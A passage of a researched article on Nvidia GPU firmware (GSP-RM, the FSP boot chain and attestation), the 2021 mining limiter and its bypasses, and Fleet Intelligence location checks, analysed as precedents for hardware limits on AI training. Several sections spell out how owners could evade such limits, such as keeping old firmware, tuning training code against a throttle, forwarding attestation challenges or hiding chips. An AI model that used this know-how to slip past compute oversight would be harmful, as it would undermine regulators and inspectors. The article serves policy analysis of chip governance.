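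Nvidia's closed, privileged code grew much larger. The blog's listing for Xavier, an Nvidia chip for cars and robots, includes a 95 KB PMU firmware image, while the GSP file is 39 MB, about 400 times larger. A TechPowerUp reader called the GSP "a backdoor that can be constantly reprogrammed" but offered no evidence. Nvidia cannot reprogram it directly, because the host has to load each new version, but owners who install one have no practical way to check what it does.

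A program that large probably also contains exploitable bugs. An attacker who took over GSP-RM on Ampere would get only light-secure privileges, but those are enough for GSP-RM to manage most of the GPU.

### Nouveau gets its clocks back

In 2022, Nvidia announced that nouveau could use the same firmware as Nvidia's own driver to control clock speeds and temperatures. This was close to what Ritger had recommended in 2014.

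At first, Nvidia distributed GSP-RM only inside its own driver packages, and licensing prevented Linux distributions from shipping the files themselves. In April 2023, airlied (2023) reported in *nouveau/gsp + kernel module firmware selection for initramfs generation* that Nvidia was working on allowing redistribution. By November it had granted permission, and 62 MB of firmware for Turing, Ampere and Ada (the RTX 40 series) went into the collection that Linux distributions share. By comparison, all of AMD's graphics firmware in that collection, covering more than a decade of products, came to 80 MB.

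Skeggs posted the code for GSP firmware support in nouveau in September 2023, then stepped down as maintainer. Airlie finished the work and merged it for Linux 6.7. The firmware "takes nearly all the GPU init and power management tasks", Airlie wrote in the merge message, quoted in Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*. Nouveau used the firmware by default only on Ada cards, and owners of Turing and Ampere cards had to switch it on.

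GSP-RM let nouveau raise the clocks of these cards for the first time. It also made Ada support possible, and nouveau's developers did not have to work out how to start the chip or manage its power. According to *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023), nouveau could not yet read the card's sensors or handle certain faults, and Nvidia had left many of the firmware's functions undocumented.

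The developers' biggest complaint was that the interface kept changing. Nvidia releases GSP-RM with its own driver, and every component has to come from the same release. A new version can change the layout of a message, so a driver written for one release may send parameters that the next one misreads. Nouveau's code therefore includes the release number in its names, such as `r535_gsp_msg` for the structure of a message in version 535. Airlie planned to stay with that version for as long as possible and to adopt another only for new hardware, a security fix or a feature that nouveau needed. He noted that nouveau's developers had no input into the firmware or control over it.

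### Nova

The changing interface helped persuade Red Hat to write a new driver. Airlie suggested in 2023 that a driver written in Rust, a newer programming language, could handle changes in the message formats more easily. The following year, Red Hat's graphics team began planning Nova, which will replace nouveau on GPUs with GSP. Phoronix's *Red Hat's Long, Rust'ed Road Ahead For Nova As Nouveau Driver Successor* reported that Nova would support only Turing and later GPUs. Its developers therefore don't need the separate firmware files and complicated start-up code that nouveau needed for each earlier generation.

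Nvidia now takes part directly in the work. The program for the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop* lists Courbot, who had left the company by 2017, as an Nvidia engineer. The workshop's topics include the design of the GSP's firmware interface, so developers outside Nvidia at least have a forum to discuss it.

Nova was still unfinished in late 2026. In June, the changes for Linux 7.2 added support for the GA100, the Ampere data-center chip, and code to start Hopper and Blackwell chips. In October, *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026) described the driver as under development, with nova-core for the hardware and firmware and nova-drm for graphics programs. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* explains that nova-core can also instruct the firmware to create virtual GPUs. In November, *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that part of this feature would arrive in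 Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6.

### Which GPUs need GSP-RM

Nvidia's closed kernel modules can run with or without the GSP, while the open ones contain only the code that uses it. Any GPU that requires the open modules therefore requires GSP-RM. In 2024 Nvidia confirmed that the open modules are required for Blackwell and for Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper GPU with an Nvidia CPU.

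| Generation | GSP-RM with Nvidia's driver | GSP-RM with nouveau or Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | Not used | Not used by nouveau; Nova does not support these GPUs |
| Turing, Ampere | Optional with the closed modules | Optional in nouveau, required in Nova |
| Ada | Optional with the closed modules | Required |
| Hopper | Required by the open modules, which Nvidia recommends | Required in Nova |
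| Grace Hopper, Blackwell | Required | Required in Nova |

It is unclear whether an ordinary H100 works with the GSP firmware turned off. Nvidia recommends the open modules for Hopper but does not require them, and the driver manual's instructions for turning the firmware off list no exceptions.

Owners of Turing and Ampere chips could avoid a use limit that Nvidia put only in GSP-RM. The owner of an A100, the main Ampere data-center GPU, could install the closed modules, set `NVreg_EnableGpuFirmware=0` and run the chip without GSP-RM, leaving the management work to the host. Nvidia could add the same limit to the closed modules, but the chip does not verify their signature, so a skilled owner could remove it. To enforce the limit on these older chips, Nvidia would have to put it in firmware that they cannot run without, such as the PMU's. Blackwell owners do not have the option of running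 their chips without GSP-RM.

### What an owner can still change

The owner of a Blackwell GPU can rewrite all the code on the host's side of the message queues. This includes the code that manages programs' memory, sets the display mode, interacts with the rest of the operating system, picks a firmware file and composes the requests to GSP-RM. The owner could remove a limit in any of this code by editing the source and rebuilding the module.

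GSP-RM initializes the GPU, manages its power, clocks and temperature, and creates and isolates virtual GPUs. Only Nvidia can change how it does these things. The half-speed rule from the first section would belong in GSP-RM, since a modified driver could request a higher clock speed but could not override the firmware's limit.

A recent project called nvdriver rewrote the host's side, using AI-assisted reverse engineering to replace Nvidia's main kernel module. According to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026), the developers report that the new module removes Nvidia's caps on video encoding sessions and its block on direct transfers between consumer cards. They tested it mostly on the V100, a Volta card that predates the GSP. The project still depends on Nvidia's own firmware, which failed to start on a Turing and an Ada card in early tests,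 according to InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You*.

Owners can also refuse to update. Nouveau stayed on version 535 for convenience, and someone avoiding a use limit could likewise stay on the last version without it. Nvidia could use the fuses to block old versions, but only on chips whose owners had installed a newer one. But a new generation of GPU needs new firmware to work at all, so if the first release included a limit, owners would have no older version to return to.

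GSP-RM could restrict a chip much more easily than it could detect what the chip is doing. The command queue carries requests to set up and manage the GPU, while programs send their calculations to the compute cores by a separate route. GSP-RM could lower the clock or refuse to set up the GPU for a new program without examining the calculations. To limit only AI training, it would need some other sign of training, such as the pattern of memory use or the load on particular parts of the chip.

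## The cryptocurrency mining limiter of 2021

Nvidia has already tried to make a GPU detect one kind of work and slow it down. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half the speed its hardware allowed and ran other programs normally. Nvidia then put the same limit on newly made versions of several faster cards. By May 2022 miners could restore full mining speed on most of these cards.

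The Ethereum network used mining to decide who could add the next entries to its records. Miners ran one input after another through a fixed hash function, and the first to get a result below a target received new coins. A miner's income therefore depended on the hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). Each hash required reading from 64 unpredictable places in a dataset of several gigabytes, so miners needed fast memory like that on gaming cards. They bought these cards in large numbers during a chip shortage. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, estimated the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. At its list price of $329, the card would have paid for itself in about 66 days.

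### What Nvidia disclosed

Wuebbling (2021) announced the limit on Nvidia's behalf in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The card's drivers would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent.

Nvidia at first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, but soon replaced this with a narrower statement. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* printed both. In the second, Nvidia said that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver because of a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's own VBIOS).

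Nvidia did not name the attributes or explain what the handshake involved, so the finer details come from outsiders. Smith wrote that the scheme relied on checking the signatures of the VBIOS and the driver. Smith also reported that the limiter looked for other signs of a mining machine, such as a card with a narrow connection to the computer or no monitor attached.

It is not obvious how a card could check a driver that runs mostly on the host. Part of the limiter may have been in the signed firmware that ships with the driver, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

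Alongside the limit, Nvidia launched CMP, a line of cards made only for mining, which had no display outputs. These cards gave miners little reason to give up gaming cards, because a gaming card with its limit removed would be the better mining machine. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists the fastest CMP card at 86 MH/s and 320 watts, and an RTX 3080 without the limit at 98 MH/s and 224 watts.

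### How long the limit held

Nvidia itself was the first to break the limit, when it released driver 470.05 in March 2021, within three weeks of the launch. The driver, which went to developers and people testing early versions of Windows, lacked part of the limiter. According to Notebookcheck, it raised the RTX 3060's mining speed from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies continued to circulate.

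The cards accepted 470.05 because it was a genuine Nvidia driver with a valid signature. It had no expiry date, so Smith expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The driver did less damage than it could have because it was for Windows, and industrial miners preferred Linux. The check on the card's connection to the computer also still worked, so the driver restored full speed only in some machines.

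Since Nvidia could not recall the faulty driver, 470.05, it changed the cards. It announced in April that any RTX 3060 shipped from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or newer. Despite its lower number, 466.27 came out after 470.05, which belonged to a separate development series. A card that only compared version numbers would have accepted 470.05, so Nvidia must have used some other test. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse in the new chips to make them reject older VBIOS versions, and that the new VBIOS rejected older drivers.

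The change did not affect the cards Nvidia had already sold. Nvidia also gave the revised cards the same name and label as the old ones, so a buyer could not tell which kind was in the box.

In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had originally gone on sale without it, so manufacturers labeled the new versions "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*).

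Miners had their first big success in August 2021. Liu reported in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* that a new version of the mining program NBMiner restored up to 70 percent of the original speed on LHR cards. The program worked on Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers, so it did not depend on the March mistake.

Full recovery took another nine months. Mann (2022), in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, reported that the mining company NiceHash had fully bypassed the limiter on every LHR card except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080. Those two had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash later got them to 90 percent of full mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

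For the RTX 3060 Ti, the hash rates were roughly as follows:

| Date | State of the limit | Hash rate (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Before late May 2021 | None | 60 |
| From late May 2021 | In force on new cards | 30 |
| August 2021 | Partly bypassed | up to 41 |
| May 2022 | Fully bypassed | 60 |

Someone who bought this card for mining in June 2021 would have lost half its output for about two months and a third of its output for the next nine. It is hard to determine whether this led to many more cards going to gamers. In May 2022, Mann said high-end cards were only just returning to their list prices, and by then the price of Ethereum was also falling.

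Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released driver 522.25, which removed the limiter. The release notes did not mention the removal, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Owners noticed because their hash rates went up. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the change with a card mining Ethereum Classic, a surviving offshoot of Ethereum that uses almost the same algorithm. The card mined more than a third faster on the new driver.

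### The 2022 intrusion

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, broke into Nvidia and stole many internal files. The group threatened to publish them unless Nvidia issued an update that removed the mining limit. The fullest official account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), which identifies Nvidia only in its footnotes.

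The demand made technical sense because miners had by then recovered only part of their speed, while an official update would have lifted the limit on every card that installed it. Lapsus$ also did not have to defeat any signature check if it could pressure Nvidia into signing the update.

Nvidia did not give in. Lapsus$ then offered to sell a bypass for $1 million plus a share of the buyer's proceeds, and the Board could not establish whether anyone paid. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* reported that the group also boasted that the stolen files included "everything about falcon", presumably meaning the GPU's control processors. About three months later, NiceHash released a full bypass but kept its method secret, so it is unclear whether the stolen files helped.

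The files that Lapsus$ released included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to verify that a program comes from Nvidia. Within days, criminals were using them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still load the malware because it has looser rules for certificates issued before July 29, 2015, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

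These certificates work on Windows and would not have let anyone sign firmware for a GPU. The Board's list of leaked material does not mention Nvidia's firmware keys. A leak of those keys would have been harder to repair, because a GPU owner who benefits from a leaked key has no reason to install an update that revokes it. Microsoft can send computers a list of certificates to reject, and most owners will want it because it protects them from malware.

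### Why the limiter weakened

The limiter had to identify mining from a program's behavior, and miners wrote the programs. The Ethereum network accepted only correct results from one function, so miners could not change what they calculated, but they could change how their software used the card. The hash rate on the screen showed them immediately whether the limiter had reacted to each attempt. Miners had thousands of cards to experiment on and could make money from each improvement, so somebody was likely to find a version that the limiter missed.

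Nvidia could have made the detector more sensitive, but the extra false alarms would have harmed other customers. Wuebbling's announcement listed weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning among the uses that people had found for GeForce cards. A false alarm could have halved the speed of any of these, or of a game, and Nvidia had introduced the limit to please gamers. Existing miners could also have avoided a stricter detector by keeping their old drivers.

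The 470.05 driver that Nvidia signed and released lacked some of the code that applied the limit, so the limiter would have failed even with a perfect mining detector.

### From mining to AI training

Recognizing AI training would be harder than recognizing mining. Mining looks very different from the work a gaming card was designed for, but companies buy data-center GPUs for AI. A rule against large training runs would also have to separate them from smaller runs and from inference, the use of a finished model, and all three consist largely of matrix multiplication.

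Developers also have more freedom than miners had. They choose the model's design, its numerical precision and how to divide the work among chips. Any of these choices can change what a detector measures, even when the developer is not trying to hide anything.

Another problem is that a large training run is spread over thousands of GPUs, whereas mining Ethereum on a single card already breaks the rule. Each chip handles a small share of the training run and may have no reliable way to determine the run's total size.

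On the other hand, hiding a training run could slow it down. Miners accepted NBMiner's partial bypass because they still made money at two-thirds of the normal speed. If disguising a training run reduced its speed by the same third, a cluster of 30,000 GPUs would do the work of 20,000. A company might still go ahead, but the limit would have slowed it considerably. Miners were also numerous, scattered and mostly anonymous, while the largest training runs take place in a few large data centers that an inspector could visit.

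If a chip responded to prohibited use by slowing down, AI developers would get the same immediate feedback that helped miners. A developer could time each training step and adjust the program until the slowdown stopped. If the chip instead sent a confidential report to an inspector, the developer would not know which version of the program had escaped detection.

Nvidia could also protect an AI detector better than it protected the mining limiter, which depended at least partly on a driver that ran on the owner's computer. On Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia could put the whole detector in GSP-RM, although owners could still change the programs it monitored.

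Research on AI chips has so far paid more attention to how a chip should respond to a restricted use than to how it would recognize one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) called for more work on how owners might get around throttling on current chips, and suggested metering electricity and clock cycles. As with Petrie's license, disguising a program would not help, but the meter would count weather forecasts as well as training runs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argued that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system, and proposed a slowdown that can vary in strength. The mining limiter is a precedent for this kind of milder response, since it halved the speed of mining without slowing games.

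Nvidia may know more about recognizing AI work than it has published. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) acknowledged that its estimates of what is feasible rested on public literature, and that chip makers may have made more progress in private.

A mistaken release would be as dangerous to a limit on AI chips as it was to the mining limiter. Firmware for AI chips also goes through internal test versions, and an engineer could sign and publish the wrong one. Nvidia could make later chips reject it, as it apparently did with the revised RTX 3060, but an owner of smuggled GPUs who obtained one release without the limit could use it for the life of the chips. An expiry date in every release would prevent this only if the chip had the trustworthy source of time that the half-speed rule also needed.

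## The security processor and attestation on Hopper and later chips

On Hopper and later GPUs, an inspector could at least find firmware that lacks a limit. These chips can produce an attestation that lists the firmware they are running, signed with a key that the owner cannot read. The inspector could compare this list with the releases known to contain the limit. The list is only as reliable as the code that produces it, which depends partly on how the chip starts.

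### Starting a Hopper GPU

On Ampere, the driver has to run several signed programs on two processors before GSP-RM can start. On Hopper and Blackwell, it only has to send one message to the FSP. Linux kernel documentation and Gu and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host. It verifies and loads its own firmware.
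2. The driver reads a status register until it shows that the FSP is ready.
3. The driver sends the Chain of Trust message. This gives the memory address of the next program, called the FMC, along with the program's SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. It also contains the settings that the GSP needs to start.
4. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies its signature and starts it.
5. The FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.

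The kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues use "First Mutable Code". The second name describes its role better, since the FMC is the first changeable program that the GSP runs.

On some boards, a separate Microchip controller, the external root of trust, authenticates the FSP's firmware before step 1, and the FSP's boot ROM then authenticates it again. In the Nvidia forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, an Nvidia engineer explained that this controller also manages the board's flash memory and any updates to it. An owner would have to get past both checks to install altered FSP firmware on such a board.

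The arrangement is still changing. Hopper uses version 1 of the Chain of Trust message and Blackwell uses version 2, according to a June patch by Hubbard (2026). The kernel documentation describes both generations as starting up without SEC2, but Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver suggesting that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell.

### How the chip recognizes Nvidia's key

The public key in step 3 looks like a weakness. The driver code in the Linux kernel (2026) takes the key from the same file as the firmware, and the owner can edit that file. An owner could substitute their own public key and sign altered firmware with the matching private key, and the hash, key and signature would all be consistent.

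To prevent this, the FSP must compare the supplied key with a value stored permanently in the chip. A digest of the accepted key would be enough and would save space, since a 3,072-bit key takes up 384 bytes and its SHA-384 digest only 48. Before checking the signature, the chip would hash the supplied key and reject it if the hash did not match the stored digest.

Nvidia's public documents do not explain whether its GPUs work this way. The closest description is a sentence in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) about using the on-die root of trust "to verify the key fused onto the GPU". The sentence covers both the GPU's identity and its firmware, so the fused key could be the chip's own identity key or one for checking firmware. According to the same paper, the GPU will run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. This requires some comparison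 of this kind, but the exact method can only be guessed.

The stored value also determines who else could sign firmware. If it matches only Nvidia's key, a regulator could not issue its own firmware for chips already sold unless Nvidia signed it.

### Confidential computing

Nvidia built attestation into Hopper for cloud customers. A cloud provider controls the host, so it can normally read whatever a customer's program keeps in memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. On the CPU, features such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a customer's virtual machine and encrypt its memory. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU to extend this protection to work the virtual machine sends to the GPU.

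*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it internally. The GPU returns results the same way.

Calculations run at full speed because the data inside the GPU is unencrypted. Transfers are slower, since the CPU can encrypt only about 4 GB per second. At that rate, filling an H100's 80 GB of memory takes about 20 seconds.

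Confidential mode is one of the FSP's knobs. Each knob has an active value, which applies now, and a persistent value, which applies from the next start. The provider can turn the mode on or off, but the change takes effect only after a reset, during which the GPU clears its memory. The provider therefore cannot read data a customer left behind by turning the mode off.

In this mode the GPU also closes its debugging port and turns off the performance counters that programmers use to see which parts of the chip are busy. Nvidia disables the counters because an outsider could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A detector for AI training would need the same kind of information. GSP-RM might still be able to collect it inside the chip, but Nvidia would then be monitoring customers in a mode it sells as private.

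A virtual machine in confidential mode also holds far fewer GPUs than a large training run needs. On Hopper, Nvidia supports up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, but the limit is still eight. A run on 8,000 GPUs would therefore need at least 1,000 virtual machines, each with its own attestations. Nvidia has also extended the mode to a cheaper card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which supports it one card at a time.

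### The keys behind an attestation

Encryption does little to protect data if the device receiving it is a fake, so a customer needs proof of the GPU's identity before sending it anything. The proof starts with a private elliptic-curve key that Nvidia burns into each H100's fuses at the factory. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacture. Customers have to take this on trust, and anyone with a surviving copy could sign reports as that chip.

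Nvidia then issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular chip. Gu and colleagues traced the whole chain, which has five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|
| Nvidia root | Its own stored copy |
| GPU model | The driver |
| Provisioner, which signs for individual chips | The driver |
| Device identity | The GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU |

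The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier ignores it because a malicious driver could supply a fake root and a false certificate chain that leads back to it.

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its factory key. At each full reset, it calculates the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so the key stays the same unless the measured firmware changes. The GPU then uses its factory key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

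Nvidia's own accounts differ on which processor handles attestation. Its patents assign the job to SEC2, a 2023 conference talk assigned it to the FSP, and the engineer on the forum described a separate partition on the GSP that signs the messages. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved the function as the design evolved. They consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security because both are trusted components of the design.

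### One exchange, from challenge to verdict

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 from a cloud provider to analyze patients' scans. The hospital's software runs in a confidential virtual machine and has to decide whether to send the scans to the GPU. Using Nvidia's online service, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The hospital's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU through the driver.
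2. The GPU prepares a report containing the nonce, identifiers for its driver and VBIOS versions, and 64 measurement records. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The software sends the report, the certificates and the nonce to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service checks that it has not already processed this nonce for this GPU. It remembers each one for 24 hours.
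5. The service follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root and checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them. It then verifies the signature on the report.
6. The service looks up Nvidia's reference values for the driver and VBIOS versions named in the report. These values come in signed files, so it verifies those signatures as well. It then compares the 64 measurements with the reference values.
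7. The service returns a signed token with the results and an expiry time. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields, which include whether the nonces matched and whether each certificate is good, revoked or unknown.
8. The hospital's software verifies the token and applies the hospital's own rules. If the result is acceptable, it sets the GPU to "ready" and sends the scans.

If a dishonest provider replaced the GPU with an imitation, the exchange would fail at step 5, because the imitation would have no private key matching a certificate from Nvidia. Replaying an old report from a genuine GPU would fail because the nonce would be wrong. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit nonces, so even a provider with a billion recorded reports would have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of having one that fits a new challenge.

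An outdated VBIOS is harder to detect. The service looks up the reference values for the version listed in the report, so an old but genuine release will match and pass unless Nvidia has revoked those values or the hospital's rules require a newer version. An inspector checking for a use limit would need a list of acceptable versions, because a mistaken release like the mining driver 470.05 would also match its reference values, if Nvidia had published any.

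Step 8 resembles a use limit in that the GPU does not start work until the customer accepts the verdict. To make the GPU wait for a regulator instead, Nvidia would have to move that decision out of software the customer controls.

The customer also depends on Nvidia for the chip, the certificates, the reference values and usually the verdict. Using another company's service doesn't remove this dependence. Intel's, for example, checks the CPU but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and returns no verdict if Nvidia's service is down. Customers without an internet connection can run the checks locally, but they still need Nvidia's reference values, and Nertney warns that their information about revoked certificates may be out of date.

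### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a genuine Nvidia GPU answered this particular challenge, and that its measured firmware and settings matched values Nvidia had published. It does not prove that the firmware is harmless or free of bugs. An inspector could see a date stored in one of the FSP's knobs, as in the half-speed example, only if Nvidia included that knob in the measurements.

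The word "driver" in the attestation report is misleading. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that a GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel module. The reply explained that the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. Attestation could therefore show that a GPU was running a release of GSP-RM that contained a limit. But if part of the limit was in the driver, as with the mining limiter, an owner could remove that part and still pass. Checking the driver requires a separate attestation from the CPU.

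A report also leaves open several things that an inspector would want to know.

None of the attestation measurements depend on where the GPU is. An owner could forward an inspector's challenge to a genuine GPU in another country and return its answer.

The device key identifies a chip but doesn't show who owns it, and the key stays the same when someone resells the chip. Nvidia could look up the first buyer in its sales records, but that buyer is often a server manufacturer.

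The GPU measures its firmware and settings, not the programs running on its compute cores. A GPU training a large model and one forecasting the weather can therefore give identical measurements.

Attestation reports can establish the minimum number of GPUs an owner has, but not the maximum. Each chip has its own certificate, so the owner cannot count one chip twice. However, an owner who declares 1,000 GPUs and produces 1,000 valid reports may have another 200 in a different building. If a known chip returns no report, it may be broken or unplugged, or the owner may be hiding what firmware it runs.

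The report also describes the GPU only at the time of the challenge. Nvidia's hardware prevents anyone from changing the firmware after it loads, but a reset lifts this protection. An owner could pass an inspection, then reset the GPU and load a different signed release, so the inspector would have to repeat the challenge at unpredictable times.

Nvidia designed these protections to keep a cloud provider away from its customers' data and does not intend them to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues note that opening the chip's package to reach the wiring is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk strongly deters someone trying to read one customer's data, but the owner of thousands of smuggled GPUs could accept losing a few dozen. If the owner extracted even one device key, ordinary software could use it to sign false reports until Nvidia found out and revoked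 the certificate.

### The 2025 security examination

Much of what outsiders know about this system comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They studied how the parts of Nvidia's confidential computing fit together and whether data stayed protected while moving between the CPU and the GPU. Their test machine had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but its software allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine.

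They had to use a different method for each part of the system, depending on how much of it Nvidia had published:

| Part | Method | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel drivers (open source) | Added code to record messages to and from the GPU | The start-up sequence, the encryption keys and the routes that data takes |
| CUDA (closed) | Substituted a modified encryption library | Which keys CUDA uses, but not how it handles most data |
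| GPU registers | Tried to read every address from the host | How many respond, but not what most of them do |
| Firmware inside the GPU | Compared the recorded messages with Nvidia's patents | The probable role of each processor |

In the register test, the researchers read 16 MB of addresses four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, the share fell to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 locations, so the GPU does hide most of its registers from the host. The researchers could not determine the purpose of every remaining location, and called on Nvidia to explain why they had to stay accessible.

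They also found that the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive 44 keys from it. The GSP and SEC2 use six keys each, and the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU use the other 32. Separate keys limit the damage if an attacker obtains one.

The researchers concluded that the system protects most data and commands in transit, but that Nvidia had to add this protection piece by piece to older software not designed for it. Some timing information and supporting data remained exposed to the host, which could use them to infer part of what the GPU was doing and, in some cases, to interfere with the order of operations. None of the reported weaknesses let the researchers forge an attestation or run unsigned firmware.

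The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia's product security team, but their paper does not record a reply. They note that newer drivers use dedicated keys for clearing memory, while earlier ones reused a key from another task. It is unclear whether Nvidia made this change because of the report.

Other outside reviews have run into similar barriers. Census Labs tested H100s on Google's cloud and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected, but it could not independently verify the root of trust for the firmware. Nertney writes that Nvidia has encrypted its firmware since the T4, a Turing data-center card, so that attackers could not easily search it for vulnerabilities. The encryption also hinders researchers who want to find vulnerabilities and report them.

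Reviewers can learn more when Nvidia cooperates. The H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, a US government validation for cryptographic products, at level 2 of 4, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, which worked with Nvidia on the validation. To rule out hidden functions, a foreign government would still need its own access to the firmware's source code and a way to confirm that the code matched the measured release.

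## Fleet Intelligence and the checking of where chips are

The time an attestation report takes to arrive gives some indication of where a GPU is, although the report itself does not show its location. If a GPU signs a fresh challenge and the answer comes back within a few milliseconds, the GPU cannot be on the other side of the world. Officials who enforce export controls want this check because smugglers buy restricted chips legally in one country and then move them to another. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, reportedly uses such delays to estimate location. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to use the service.

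### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia presented the service in December 2025 as a way to keep data centers running well. Operators who installed it would get a dashboard of their GPUs' power use, temperature and errors. Nvidia said that the service was optional, that its software could read data but not change settings, and that Nvidia GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology". The announcement did not mention smuggling. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

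Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. By early November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg.

On November 30, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the US. By then it described the tool as a way to verify the location and identity of its products for export compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also continue to check shipped products at customers' sites.

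Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia did not give a start date in its announcement, list the GPU models covered, or explain what would happen to an operator who refused. Nvidia put the number of monitored GPUs at more than 100,000 but gave no total for GPUs in use. It runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service, so the monitored GPUs are probably a small share of the total.

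Some sellers have their own reasons to cooperate. Earlier in November, the Commerce Department had begun requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved.

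On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the tool to the Senate Banking Committee as a way to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

### What an operator could uninstall

According to NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide*, Fleet Intelligence depends on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on the host. The agent collects telemetry, routine data about the state of the GPUs and the machines around them, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

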